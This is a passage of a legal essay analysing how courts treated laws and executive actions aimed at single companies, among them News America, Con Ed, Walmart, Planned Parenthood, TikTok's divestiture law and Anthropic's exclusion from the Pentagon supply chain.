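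News America asked for extensions anyway, and the FCC replied that the clause prevented it from considering them. In *News America Publishing, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1988), a D.C. Circuit panel voted 2–1 to strike down the ban on extensions. Judge Stephen Williams wrote the opinion, and ten years later he upheld the limit on BellSouth.

The FCC argued for rational-basis review because ownership rules concern the structure of broadcasting, where scarce frequencies give the government more freedom to regulate than it has with newspapers. Williams accepted that broadcasters get less protection but thought the clause was structural only in form, because it could never affect anyone except Murdoch. When a law affecting speech leaves out cases that look the same as those it covers, a court has reason to suspect that the real target is the speaker's message. Williams therefore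 required more than "minimum rationality". He did not say how much more, because he thought the clause would fail any stricter test.

The FCC argued that Congress might have wanted to stop temporary waivers from becoming permanent. Williams called the clause "astonishingly underinclusive" for that purpose. If News America had sold its Boston station to the *Boston Globe*, the *Globe* could have obtained a new waiver and then an extension. A broadcaster with four years left on its license could have bought a newspaper and automatically received a four-year waiver. Murdoch was different only because his waivers already existed on December 22, 1987. The Supreme Court had let New Orleans draw a similar line by date for its pushcart vendors, but Williams rejected that reasoning for a law that affected speech.

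The Senate debated the clause a month after passing it. Senator Lowell Weicker called Murdoch "the No. 1 dirt bag owner" of any media in the country, and others complained that Murdoch had broken a promise to sell. Williams quoted these speeches at length but did not rely on them to infer a motive, and News America won without having to prove that Congress disliked its newspapers.

Judge Spottswood Robinson, dissenting, pointed out that the ownership rule itself served free speech. He also pointed out that the FCC's waivers had lasted between 18 months and three years, so no other company would need an extension for a long time, and Congress could write a permanent rule before then. Robinson suspected that his colleagues were applying a stricter test than they admitted. His timing argument is a good one, and the Supreme Court had accepted a similar argument about Nixon's papers. But Congress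 could easily have covered future waivers too and capped their total length, and nobody in the case offered a policy reason for leaving every other publisher better off than Murdoch.

News America won only the right to have the FCC consider its request, and it had already sold the *Post*. The FCC officially lost the case, but its general counsel was pleased with the result, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Restores FCC's Right to Grant Murdoch Waivers*. The agency later gave Fox a permanent waiver for New York, which civil-rights and media groups challenged before the D.C. Circuit (1995).

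Williams noted that singling out one party raises concerns like those behind the ban on bills of attainder, but he did not decide News America's claim on that ground. A company may not need the attainder clause to challenge a law that burdens its speech. Consolidated Edison, an electric utility, had no such speech argument, so its case depended on whether the law was a punishment.

### Con Edison's power plant

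In 2000 Consolidated Edison, or Con Ed, supplied New York City with electricity and owned Indian Point 2, a nuclear plant in Westchester County. The plant's steam generators were a Westinghouse model with tubes that tended to corrode. By 1997 seven of the eight plants using the model had replaced it. Con Ed had bought replacements in 1985 but never installed them. On February 15, 2000, a tube cracked and released radioactive steam into water that was supposed to stay clean. Investigators found no raised radiation outside the site. Con Ed shut the plant and installed the new generators by January 2001. In the meantime it bought electricity elsewhere and passed the cost on to its customers.

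New York's Public Service Commission, which sets electricity rates, could already review whether a utility had spent money prudently and order it to refund whatever it should not have spent. The commission opened such a review in March 2000. That same month the legislature introduced a bill and passed it within a week, and the governor signed it in August. The statute declared that Con Ed had "failed to exercise reasonable care", barred it from recovering any of the cost of replacement power, and required the commission to order refunds. The commission estimated the cost to Con Ed at about $250 million.

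In *Consolidated Edison Company of New York, Inc. v. Pataki* (2002), the Second Circuit held that the statute was a bill of attainder. It was the first federal appeals court to rule that companies can invoke the Bill of Attainder Clause, reasoning in part that a penalty on a company falls on its shareholders. The judges found no earlier case in which a corporation had won on this ground.

The court first considered whether the statute assigned guilt. It dealt with one past event, declared Con Ed at fault and attached a consequence to that fault, while the body responsible for deciding the same question was still considering it. Chief Judge John Walker wrote that this retrospective focus was "essential" to the result.

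Walker then asked whether the burden was a punishment. Confiscation of property is a historical punishment, but he left open whether denying a utility a rate increase amounts to confiscation. He decided the case on the functional test instead. He recognized two legitimate purposes for the statute, sparing customers the cost of the company's negligence and giving a monopoly some incentive to avoid waste. Both would have justified making Con Ed absorb the *extra* cost of an unplanned shutdown, such as overtime pay, damage to other equipment, or power bought when prices were high.

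The statute covered all the replacement power, however. Con Ed would have had to close the plant whenever it installed new generators, and it could have charged customers for the electricity it bought during the closure. A substantial part of the $250 million was therefore money that a perfectly careful company would also have spent and recovered. Taking that part away neither compensated customers for negligence nor discouraged it, and the court could see no purpose for it except punishment. A senator who managed the bill had said it would "stop them and punish them". Walker said a few such remarks would not have been enough by themselves, but they supported the inference of punishment that the court had drawn from the costs.

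The statute itself mentioned a third possible purpose, nuclear safety. The court refused to consider it because Congress has reserved nuclear safety regulation to the federal government. Federal law can thus deprive a state of the best justification for a law without displacing the law itself.

The Bell companies faced restrictions that were in some ways heavier, since they lost access to whole markets. But the restrictions applied to future business and ended when a company opened its network to rivals, which also removed most of the danger. Con Ed could stop new costs from building up by replacing its generators, but it could do nothing to recover the cost of an outage that had already happened. Congress had imposed the Bell conditions in place of an older, stricter settlement, whereas New York's legislature took over a case pending before a regulator. The burden on Con Ed was also larger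 than the harm its delay had caused.

Walker stressed that legislatures have considerably more power to change future rates, even for a single utility. New York could also have changed the commission's review procedure for every utility. The ruling left the commission's review in place, so Con Ed could still lose some of the money through the ordinary process.

The trial judge had also found an equal protection violation. The appeals court did not decide that question but doubted that Con Ed would win on it, because the statute probably had a rational basis. Con Ed had a better claim under the attainder clause, because that clause let the court consider whether the size of the burden matched the statute's purpose.

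### Walmart's health spending

Maryland's Fair Share Health Care Fund Act of January 2006 applied to private employers with at least 10,000 workers in the state, without naming any company. A for-profit employer had to spend at least 8 percent of its Maryland payroll on health insurance or pay the difference to the state, which would use the money for Medicaid, the public health program for people with low incomes. The cost of Medicaid and related programs in Maryland had grown from $3.46 billion to $4.7 billion in three years, and legislators had heard that many Walmart workers relied on public programs because the company's benefits were poor.

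Four employers were large enough, and only one of them had to do anything. In *Retail Industry Leaders Ass'n v. Fielder* (2006), the federal district court in Maryland described how the others avoided the spending requirement:

- Johns Hopkins University met a lower standard of 6 percent that the legislature had set for nonprofits.
- Northrop Grumman, a defense contractor with many well-paid employees, lobbied successfully for a provision that let employers leave out pay above the state's median household income.
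- Giant Food, a supermarket chain, already spent well over 8 percent and had lobbied for the bill.

That left Walmart, which had about 16,000 workers in Maryland and told legislators that it spent between 7 and 8 percent.

Together, these adjustments look as if the drafters had a target in mind and changed the formula until it excluded everyone else. Still, each adjustment has a plausible reason, and the class was open to other employers that grew past 10,000 workers. The legislative research staff's report on the bill discussed the benefits of only one employer, Walmart.

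A retailers' trade association that included Walmart sued on three grounds: equal protection, the Maryland constitution's ban on special laws, and *preemption*, meaning that federal law displaces a state law. It asked for judgment without a trial only on equal protection and preemption. Judge Frederick Motz rejected the equal-protection claim, holding that the Act would survive rational-basis review, according to JURIST's *Federal judge strikes down Maryland Wal-Mart health care law* (2006). But he also held that a federal statute preempted the Act, and the state appealed. The association appealed the equal-protection ruling, but the appeals court did not need to decide that question, so Motz's ruling is the only one on it.

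The federal statute was the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which governs employers' benefit plans. ERISA displaces state laws that "relate to" those plans, so that a national employer can run one plan under one set of rules. In *Retail Industry Leaders Association v. Fielder* (2007), Judge Paul Niemeyer of the Fourth Circuit, writing for a 2–1 majority, agreed with Motz.

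Maryland argued that its Act did not regulate benefit plans because an employer could simply pay the state. Niemeyer answered that no reasonable employer would, since spending on workers' health helps a company recruit and keep them, while paying the state brings no such benefit. Walmart had also said it would increase benefits. The Act therefore amounted to an order to change the company's health plan. Two localities in New York had passed similar measures, and Minnesota was considering one. If all of them stood, Walmart would have had to keep separate accounts and perhaps separate plans for each place.

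Judge Blane Michael, dissenting, thought employers had a real choice because they could pay the assessment and leave their plans unchanged. He added that the federal government had encouraged states to find new ways of paying for Medicaid. He and the majority disagreed about how expensive the alternative to a mandate must be before employers no longer have a real choice.

The narrow targeting was not illegal, but it weakened Maryland's defense. The state called the Act a tax, partly because federal courts generally may not block state taxes. But taxes usually fall on many people, and Motz observed that "a 'class' of one could not be narrower". Niemeyer also thought it a stretch to call a measure written for one employer a general way of raising revenue. Evidence that legislators had meant to change Walmart's behavior also made it harder for the state to argue that the company was free to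 ignore them.

### Planned Parenthood's Medicaid funds

Preemption can defeat a state law but not an act of Congress, so an organization that Congress targets through federal funding has to rely on the Constitution.

Planned Parenthood is a national federation of 47 separate nonprofit members that run about 600 health centers, and Medicaid covers half of their patient visits. Federal law already bars Medicaid from paying for most abortions, but Medicaid does pay for family planning. Bills in Congress to cut off Planned Parenthood by name had failed for years. A 2017 proposal instead used a threshold of $350 million a year in Medicaid payments, which no other abortion provider exceeded, but it also failed.

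The version that became law on July 4, 2025, as section 71113 of a large tax and spending act, withheld Medicaid money for a year from any organization that met four criteria. The organization had to be a nonprofit, serve as an "essential community provider" working mainly in family planning and reproductive health, perform abortions outside narrow exceptions, and have received more than $800,000 from Medicaid in fiscal year 2023. Thirty-seven Planned Parenthood members and two unrelated organizations, in Maine and Massachusetts, met the criteria. The ban also covered these organizations' "affiliates," a term the act did not define.

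The federation and two members sued in Massachusetts. On July 21 Judge Indira Talwani blocked enforcement against the members that did not meet the criteria themselves, and a week later she extended the order to all members. She found the plaintiffs likely to win on every claim she considered, including attainder and equal protection. The First Circuit suspended her orders in September and set them aside on December 12, 2025, in *Planned Parenthood Federation of America, Inc. v. Kennedy* (2025).

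Judge Gustavo Gelpí, writing for all three judges, accepted much of what Talwani had found, including that the provision would hurt the clinics badly, that it fitted its stated purpose imperfectly, and that several legislators had wanted to defund Planned Parenthood in particular. But he concluded that none of this made it a punishment. Like the Fifth Circuit in the Bell case, he distinguished the clinics from the people in *Cummings* and *Lovett*, who could do nothing to get their work back. Section 71113 set a condition for future money, which a clinic could meet by no longer performing abortions. One congressman had called the organization "Child Abuse, Incorporated", but Gelpí reasoned that a call to defund is a call for a change of conduct unless it refers to some past act.

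Gelpí contrasted this record with the one in Con Ed, where the court had found both evidence of a wish to punish and costs that no other purpose could explain. He also gave Congress more leeway because it was deciding how to spend federal money, and said a court should find such a decision punitive only when the record compels it. That reasoning is less helpful to a government that restricts what a company may sell to private customers.

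Gelpí wrote that punishments look backward and are different from burdens on future conduct. That distinction is hard to reconcile with *Brown*, which counted prevention among the purposes of punishment. Clinics also had less chance to avoid losing funding than the opinion suggests, because the provision's coverage depended on whether a clinic performed abortions as of October 1, 2025, and how much Medicaid money it had received in 2023. The First Circuit did not discuss whether a clinic that stopped performing abortions after October could regain its funding before the year ended.

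On equal protection, the judges disagreed about whether the law burdened a fundamental right. Talwani had read "affiliates" to mean that a member that performed no abortions might have to leave the federation to keep its funding. That would burden the First Amendment freedom to associate, so she applied strict scrutiny. The First Circuit read the word to cover only organizations under common corporate control, partly because the broader reading would have raised constitutional doubts. This reading removed the burden, so the court applied rational-basis review. The government won easily under that standard because Congress could plausibly have started with the providers that depended most on Medicaid, since they had the strongest reason to change their practices.

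The First Circuit decided only that the challengers were unlikely to win. Bloomberg Government's *First Circuit Reverses Block on Trump's Planned Parenthood Cuts* (2025) reported that the case would return to Talwani's court. As enacted, the ban covered services provided in the year after July 4, 2025, so its original term ended in July 2026.

### Five warning signs

The four laws can be compared on the features that caused trouble for governments in court.

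| Warning sign | News America | Con Ed | Walmart | Planned Parenthood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame for past conduct | Only in speeches after passage | Yes, in the statute itself | No | No, according to the First Circuit |
| No way out | Yes, no extension was possible | Yes, for costs already incurred | No, it could spend more on benefits | No, though the date may have limited the exit |
| Criterion unrelated to the harm | Yes, the date of the waivers | In part, it covered ordinary costs | Mostly related | Loosely related |
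| Burden on speech or association | Yes | No | No | Not after the court's narrow reading |
| Conflict with federal law | No | In part, it ruled out the safety purpose | Yes | No |

These signs do not matter equally. Conflict with federal law was enough to defeat Maryland's Act, even though the Act had a way out and a criterion connected to the problem. A poor fit between criterion and harm did not defeat the law aimed at Planned Parenthood, and the lack of a way out did not defeat the laws aimed at Kaspersky and Huawei. Poor fit defeated a law when something else made the judges look closely at it. In News America that was the burden on speech, and in Con Ed it was the statute's declaration that one company was at fault.

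This also affects how easily a legislature can fix a law after losing in court. Congress could have written a limit on waivers for every publisher, and New York could have confined its statute to the extra costs of the accident or left the matter to the commission. Maryland had no similar option, because a broader law requiring every large employer to spend 8 percent would also have conflicted with ERISA.

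## The TikTok divestiture law

The law that told TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market combined features found separately in earlier cases. Congress named its target, as it had with Kaspersky, and the target was a publisher of sorts, as Rupert Murdoch's companies were. TikTok also stood to lose its whole American audience, a larger loss than any that courts had approved before. All twelve judges who heard the case, in two courts, upheld the law. The President then declined to enforce it for a year and approved a sale that may not meet the law's terms.

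### From executive orders to a statute

TikTok is a short-video app with about 170 million monthly users in the United States and more than a billion worldwide. An algorithm picks the videos each user sees, based on what that user watches, follows and comments on. TikTok Inc., a California company, runs the app in the United States, but its ultimate parent is ByteDance, which has large operations in China. Chinese law can require ByteDance to help the state's intelligence agencies and to give the government access to its data. American officials feared that China could use the app to gather data on Americans and secretly change what they saw.

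In August 2020 President Trump issued two orders against ByteDance. One used emergency powers to ban certain dealings with the company, and two courts blocked it because it exceeded those powers. The other required ByteDance to sell the assets behind TikTok's American service. TikTok challenged that order too, and the court paused the case in 2021 so that the Biden administration could look for a solution short of a sale.

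In its last offer, made in August 2022, TikTok proposed to put its American users' personal data under the control of a separate US subsidiary, let the American cloud company Oracle inspect its code, and give the government power to shut the app down in some circumstances. Officials rejected the offer because some data would still have gone to China, ByteDance executives could still have directed the American business, and the government had no reliable way to check whether ByteDance was keeping its promises. The House then approved a divestiture bill in March 2024 by 352 votes to 65, and the Senate passed it in April, 79 to 18, as part of a larger spending package.

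### Two tracks and one exit

The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act both names specific firms and provides a way to designate others. Congress itself listed apps operated by ByteDance, TikTok, their subsidiaries, or any successor that a foreign adversary still controls. For other companies, the Act sets up a general process in which the President decides whether their apps are covered.

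The general track can cover any company that has more than a million monthly users, runs an app that lets people create accounts and share content, and is controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A company counts as controlled if it is based in one of those countries, if people or firms based there own at least 20 percent of it, or if they direct it. The President must also find that the company is a significant threat to national security. Before doing so, the President must publish a notice and, at least 30 days ahead, send Congress a public report that describes the threat and lists the assets the company would have to sell. Apps mainly for reviews of products, businesses or travel are exempt.

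Both tracks lead to the same ban, which forbids app stores to distribute the app and hosting companies to keep it running for users in the United States. The ban does not apply to the app's owner. The penalty is up to $5,000 for each American user, or up to about $850 billion for an app of TikTok's size.

The ban starts 270 days after Congress or the President lists the app. For TikTok that meant January 19, 2025, the day before a new president took office. The President may postpone the date once, by up to 90 days, after certifying to Congress that there is a path to a sale, evidence of significant progress toward it, and binding agreements to complete it.

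A company can avoid the ban through a "qualified divestiture". The President must determine that the sale would end the foreign adversary's control and rule out any operational relationship between the American app and its former owners, including cooperation in running the recommendation algorithm or an agreement to share data. A qualifying sale after the deadline lifts the ban.

Divestiture, like the Bell companies' route into long distance, is tied to the harm Congress had in mind, but it is harder to carry out. A Bell company could open its own network to rivals, whereas ByteDance needed a buyer, the President's approval and, because China restricts the export of TikTok's algorithm, the Chinese government's consent.

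### Speech in the appeals court

TikTok, ByteDance and several users filed their challenges directly in the D.C. Circuit, the only court where the Act allows them. The court ruled on December 6, 2024, and considered only the provisions that name TikTok, because the President had not yet used the general track. It decided the free speech claims first and relied on that decision in the rest of the ruling.

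Judge Douglas Ginsburg's majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024) rejected the government's argument that the case did not involve the First Amendment. Selecting and arranging videos is a form of speech, as the government conceded, and the Act burdened one company that does this.

The harder question was how strict the test should be. TikTok argued that naming a single speaker was enough to trigger strict scrutiny. The court answered, as it had in BellSouth's case, that naming is not enough when some special characteristic of the speaker explains the difference in treatment. But the government had given two reasons for the law, a worry about data that was unrelated to the content of the videos and a worry about covert manipulation that plainly was related to it. Ginsburg and Judge Neomi Rao assumed without deciding that strict scrutiny applied, and held that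 the law satisfied it under either reason.

The evidence about data collection was strong. TikTok's own privacy policy described collecting keystroke patterns, location and browsing history, and the government showed that China had been building datasets on Americans for years, partly through investments in foreign companies. The evidence about manipulation was thinner, and the government admitted it had no specific intelligence that China had ever made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. It relied instead on ByteDance's record of censoring content elsewhere at China's demand, and the judges found it striking that TikTok never squarely denied manipulating content at China's direction. They accepted that in national security the government may act on informed judgment before a risk materializes. This deference made it much easier for the law to survive strict scrutiny, which is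 normally very hard to do.

TikTok offered its 2022 proposal as a milder measure that would work about as well, and it asked for a hearing on the facts. The court refused the hearing because the two sides mostly agreed about what the proposal contained and disagreed about whether it was enough. The judges would not replace the government's assessment of the risk with their own. They added that giving the government power to shut down a major platform would itself create a free-speech problem.

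TikTok also accused Congress of disguising a ban. In its petition, TikTok (2024) argued that "in reality, there is no choice" between selling and closing. It said that 270 days was too short to separate a business so entangled with ByteDance, that the exemption for review apps meant the general track covered almost no companies, and that some members of Congress had attacked the app's content. The government did not dispute that the deadline was too short. The judges replied that TikTok could still be sold after the deadline, and that its new owners could keep showing exactly the same mix of videos. They refused to strike down the law over stray remarks, and noted that Congress did not have to include a general track at all.

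TikTok also argued that when Congress legislates about one company, it must make findings that explain why, a requirement that would have affected every rule that names a firm. The court held that Congress need not compile the kind of record that an agency does. But the opinion calls its conclusion "fact-bound" and gives heavy weight to years of investigation by both political branches, so it would offer less support to a statute without such a history.

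Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan agreed with the result but would have applied intermediate scrutiny, mainly because of the history of similar restrictions. Congress has restricted foreign control of mass communications since the Radio Act of 1912, which limited radio licenses to American citizens and companies, and the FCC had recently revoked the operating authority of Chinese-controlled telephone carriers. He also thought the concern about manipulation did not depend on any particular message. For instance, China might promote anti-Chinese videos to manufacture a grievance against the United States, and Congress would object to that too.

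The choice of test matters for laws with a weaker record. Under intermediate scrutiny, a milder alternative does not defeat a law as long as the measure Congress chose is not substantially broader than necessary. If that test had applied, the long argument over TikTok's 2022 proposal would have mattered little.

### Why naming TikTok did not deny it equal protection

TikTok objected that Congress had named it alone and left other foreign-controlled apps to the Act's general designation process. It relied mainly on the ruling for News America. The D.C. Circuit had already found that the Act survived strict scrutiny, so it could reject the claim quickly, but it also explained why Congress could name TikTok.

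The government had identified dangers specific to TikTok, and TikTok could not name a comparable platform in the United States with equivalent ties to China. Naming the app let Congress deal with a known risk at once, while the general track let the President address similar risks that might appear later. The judges distinguished News America's case, in which the date of Murdoch's waivers had little to do with any harm, because TikTok was set apart by its Chinese parent, which was also the source of the danger.

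The judges added that TikTok had in some respects received more process than companies on the general track, which are entitled only to the public notice and the report to Congress. TikTok had taken part in at least 14 meetings or calls with officials and made nine written presentations, and Congress had considered its case individually.

This argument about process is weaker than the argument about risk, because negotiating with officials who are free to refuse is not a hearing. The Act also lets a company on the general track argue in court that the President had the facts wrong or skipped a step. TikTok, like Kaspersky after Congress named it, could challenge only the constitutionality of the statute.

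### Attainder and the forced sale

Nobody disputed that the Act was specific enough to be a bill of attainder. The government argued that the constitutional ban on such bills does not protect corporations, and the court again assumed, without deciding, that it does. The outcome therefore depended on the three tests for whether a law imposes punishment.

On the historical test, TikTok compared the Act to confiscation and to laws that drove people out of their professions. The court answered that the Act required a sale, for which the seller would be paid. It repeated its view from Kaspersky's case that barring a company from a business is different from barring a person from a profession. The court considered the restrictions on the Bell companies the closest precedent. TikTok could sell and return to the market at any time, and the court had already held in a BellSouth case that a law that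 leaves that option open falls outside the historical meaning of punishment.

Because the Act had just passed strict scrutiny, it was almost certain to pass the functional test. Ginsburg described it as a conventional response to a security risk, which is to remove the risk. He wrote that the motivational test "hardly merits discussion" because TikTok had nothing close to the unmistakable evidence of an intent to punish that the test requires.

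This part of the ruling is only about four pages long and leaves a serious objection unanswered. Steilen's brief supporting TikTok had pointed to the old conditional attainders, which suggest that a law can still be punishment in the historical sense even if it gives its target a way to avoid the penalty. The comparison with the Bell companies is also loose, because they kept their local telephone business throughout, while TikTok would have lost its entire American market without a sale.

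The court could have answered Steilen by pointing out that this exit, like the Bell companies', was tied to the harm. That answer works only if a sale was possible. The court addressed the claim that it was not when it considered TikTok's argument that the Act took its property without compensation. That argument required a complete loss of economic value, and the judges found none, since TikTok could sell its code, user base and brand even without the algorithm. To the extent that a sale was impractical, they blamed China's export rules and refused to let a foreign adversary make an American law unconstitutional by obstructing it.

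That reasoning settles who is to blame for a blocked sale, but it helps less in deciding whether the law is a punishment. If Congress expects another government to block a sale, the option to sell is weaker evidence that Congress wanted a sale rather than a ban.

### What the Supreme Court decided

TikTok asked the Supreme Court to step in before the deadline. The justices took the case on December 18, 2024, heard argument on January 10 and ruled a week later, two days before the ban was due to start. They agreed to consider only whether the Act violated the First Amendment as applied to TikTok and its users, so they did not review the D.C. Circuit's rulings on equal protection, attainder and takings. Other appeals courts may disagree with those rulings, but anyone arguing that a law naming a technology company is a bill of attainder will have to address the attainder ruling.

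The Supreme Court's unsigned opinion in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) is more cautious than the appeals court's at nearly every step. The justices were unsure whether a rule about who controls a company regulates speech at all, so they assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought the assumption was unnecessary because earlier cases left no doubt that it did. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the Act based on the data concern alone.

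The Court first warned that laws singling out one speaker are often a way of controlling content. Courts apply strict scrutiny to them when the choice of speaker reflects a preference about what people say. But a special characteristic of the speaker can justify different treatment, and the justices found one in TikTok's case because a foreign adversary could use its control of the company to collect personal data on 170 million Americans. They contrasted the Act with a California law on violent video games, which the Court had struck down in 2011 partly because the state had singled out one kind of seller without a persuasive reason.

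TikTok objected that the Act was underinclusive, since many other apps collect as much data. The Court replied that the government need not address every part of a problem at once. It also accepted that China might demand the data, without requiring proof that it had already done so. It called the Act a conditional ban that would last only until a sale ended Chinese control.

The concern about manipulation could have brought back strict scrutiny. The justices avoided this by concluding that Congress would have passed the same law for data protection alone. The House committee's report dealt overwhelmingly with data, and no legislator appeared to have disputed that risk. Any judgment about what a legislature would have done is somewhat speculative, and this one let the Court leave the most contested part of the case undecided. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, was glad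 that the Court had not endorsed the argument about manipulation. He wrote that somebody else might call editorial discretion what the government calls covert manipulation. He seriously doubted that the law was neutral about content, but he thought it would survive a stricter test because the danger of espionage was real and officials had spent years exploring alternatives.

The Court stressed the "inherent narrowness" of its holding. It acknowledged that data collection is common, but held that TikTok's scale, its exposure to a foreign adversary, and the sensitivity of the data justified different treatment. "A law targeting any other speaker would by necessity entail a distinct inquiry," the Court wrote. The justices also noted how little time they had been given and warned against settling too much about new technology. The decision is therefore good authority for naming a company when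 the legislature can point to a well-documented danger specific to that company. A domestic company with no foreign owner could easily distinguish the case.

### A law upheld and then left unenforced

The D.C. Circuit had predicted that the threat of penalties might drive app stores away from TikTok even if nobody enforced the Act. On January 18, 2025, Apple and Google removed TikTok from their app stores, and the service went offline in the United States. Within hours, Donald Trump, who was two days from returning to office, promised an extension, and the service came back.

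On January 20 Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the Act until April 5. Later orders moved the date to June 19, September 17 and December 16, according to the White House's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security*, a September 25 order that delayed enforcement again. The Act had allowed one extension of up to 90 days and required evidence of significant progress toward a sale, as CBS News' *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban* points out. Trump did not try to fit his orders within that limit. They were framed as delays in enforcement, so the ban remained law throughout, and the companies that carried TikTok were relying on a promise that the government would not penalize them.

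The long delay is hard to reconcile with one reason the appeals court gave for allowing Congress to name TikTok, which was that naming the company ensured a prompt response to a pressing danger. The President's later inaction does not undo Congress's reasons for acting, and courts judge a statute on the record behind it. But the inaction suggests some caution about the judges' deference to the executive branch's view that only a sale would be enough.

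The September order also approved the outline of a deal. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the President determined that a joint venture with majority American ownership, in which ByteDance would hold less than 20 percent, would be a qualified divestiture. TikTok had called divestiture impossible, but the parties completed this one on January 22, 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech executives sue Trump and Bondi over TikTok deal* reports that Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX each own 15 percent as managing investors. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the share at which the Act treats a company as controlled by a foreign adversary. Trump publicly thanked China's president, Xi Jinping, for approving the deal.

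It is doubtful that the terms satisfy the Act, which requires the President to find that a sale rules out any operational relationship with ByteDance, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm. ByteDance still owns the algorithm and licenses it to the joint venture, which retrains it on American users' data stored in the United States. ByteDance subsidiaries handle e-commerce, advertising and marketing, and the chief executive of the global TikTok business sits on the venture's board.

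The best defense of the deal is that it addresses the concern the Supreme Court relied on. The justices accepted the ban on cooperation over the algorithm because ByteDance used Americans' data to train it in China. If the training now takes place in the United States and the data stay there, much of that concern disappears. Yet the deal also resembles the 2022 proposal, which the government told the courts was not safe enough. That proposal included a separate American entity, oversight by Oracle and an algorithm that ByteDance developed. The main difference is that American investors now own most of the venture.

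The deal may also have allowed the government to use TikTok again. Congress had banned the app from government devices in 2022. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (July 2026) reported that the administration's lawyers now thought it could use TikTok, based on an interpretation of the word "owned" that the article ridiculed.

ByteDance had no reason to challenge the extensions or the sale, so the challenge came from people with an indirect interest. In March 2026 two software engineers, Zhaocheng Anthony Tan, who owns shares in Google's parent Alphabet, and Garrett Reid, who owns shares in Meta, sued the President and the Attorney General in the D.C. Circuit. A former employee of ByteDance's American business joined them later, and the court allowed that person to remain anonymous. Through their lawyer, Brendan Ballou, they allege in *Tan v. Trump Motion to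 Amend* (2026) that the extensions and the sale both broke the law, that ByteDance staff still receive aggregated data on American users, and that Trump turned down an offer $6 billion higher in favor of investors who had supported his political projects or his businesses. They want the court to declare the extensions and the approval of the sale unlawful and to order the investigations that the Act requires.

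Courts normally let the executive decide when to enforce a law. The petitioners respond that the Act does not give the Attorney General that choice, because it provides that the Attorney General "shall" investigate possible violations.

The government has asked the court to dismiss the case before it reaches that question. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*, the government argues that the petitioners sued too late, because the Act allows 90 days and the President made the relevant determination in September 2025. The petitioners count from when the deal closed in January, which would put them well within the limit. The government also argues that they lack standing, meaning they have not suffered the kind of direct injury that lets a person sue. A fall in a company's share price is ordinarily the company's injury, and neither Alphabet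 nor Meta has joined the suit. Reid alleges a more direct injury, that ByteDance can still access his data as a TikTok user.

In July 2026 the court left the motion to dismiss for the judges who will hear the whole case, which was still pending in mid-November. If the government is right about standing, probably only a large competitor willing to challenge the President could bring a better case.

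## Anthropic and the Pentagon: one AI company excluded under two statutes

Congress itself singled out Kaspersky, Huawei and TikTok, but a cabinet member singled out Anthropic, an American AI developer. In early 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Department of Defense, now called the Department of War, barred the company from the Pentagon's supply chain under two general procurement statutes. Challenges under the two statutes go to different courts, so Anthropic went to both. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco threw out one exclusion, and in September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other.

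### The contract dispute

Anthropic makes Claude, a family of large language models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, often argues in public for limits on dangerous uses of AI. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the company's history with the Pentagon, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By the summer of 2025, Anthropic had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million and a top-secret facility clearance, which it received after 18 months of vetting.

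National-security agencies used a special version, Claude Gov, on looser terms than ordinary customers. They could use it to analyze foreign intelligence and run offensive cyber operations. The terms still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks and attacks targets on its own.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Hegseth required similar wording in the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI can do when they wrote surveillance law. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

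Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply what national defense requires, to force it to comply. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

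The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. A little over an hour later Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and directed his department to label it a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal determination followed on March 3, and Anthropic received notice the next day.

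### Two statutes and two courts

A *supply-chain risk* label lets the government exclude a supplier on national-security grounds. Congress wrote section 3252 of title 10 in 2010, when it worried that a global technology industry left military networks open to attack. Section 4713 of title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Under either statute, an official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. CGTN (2026) reported that the government had never before publicly applied the label to an American company under these statutes.

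| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Systems covered | The Pentagon's national-security systems | Information technology used by federal agencies |
| Notice to the company | The statute requires none in advance | Required in advance, unless national security is urgently at stake |
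| Where to sue | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |
| Outcome for Anthropic | Won, August 27, 2026 | Lost, September 25, 2026 |

Hegseth used both statutes at once, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9. In San Francisco it challenged the section 3252 label, Trump's order to the agencies, and Hegseth's ban on contractors. In Washington it challenged only the section 4713 exclusion.

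### The ruling in San Francisco

Lin temporarily blocked all three measures on March 26. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim, without a trial. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier and that courts owe it deference on national security, but she concluded that the government had used national security as an excuse to punish a critic.

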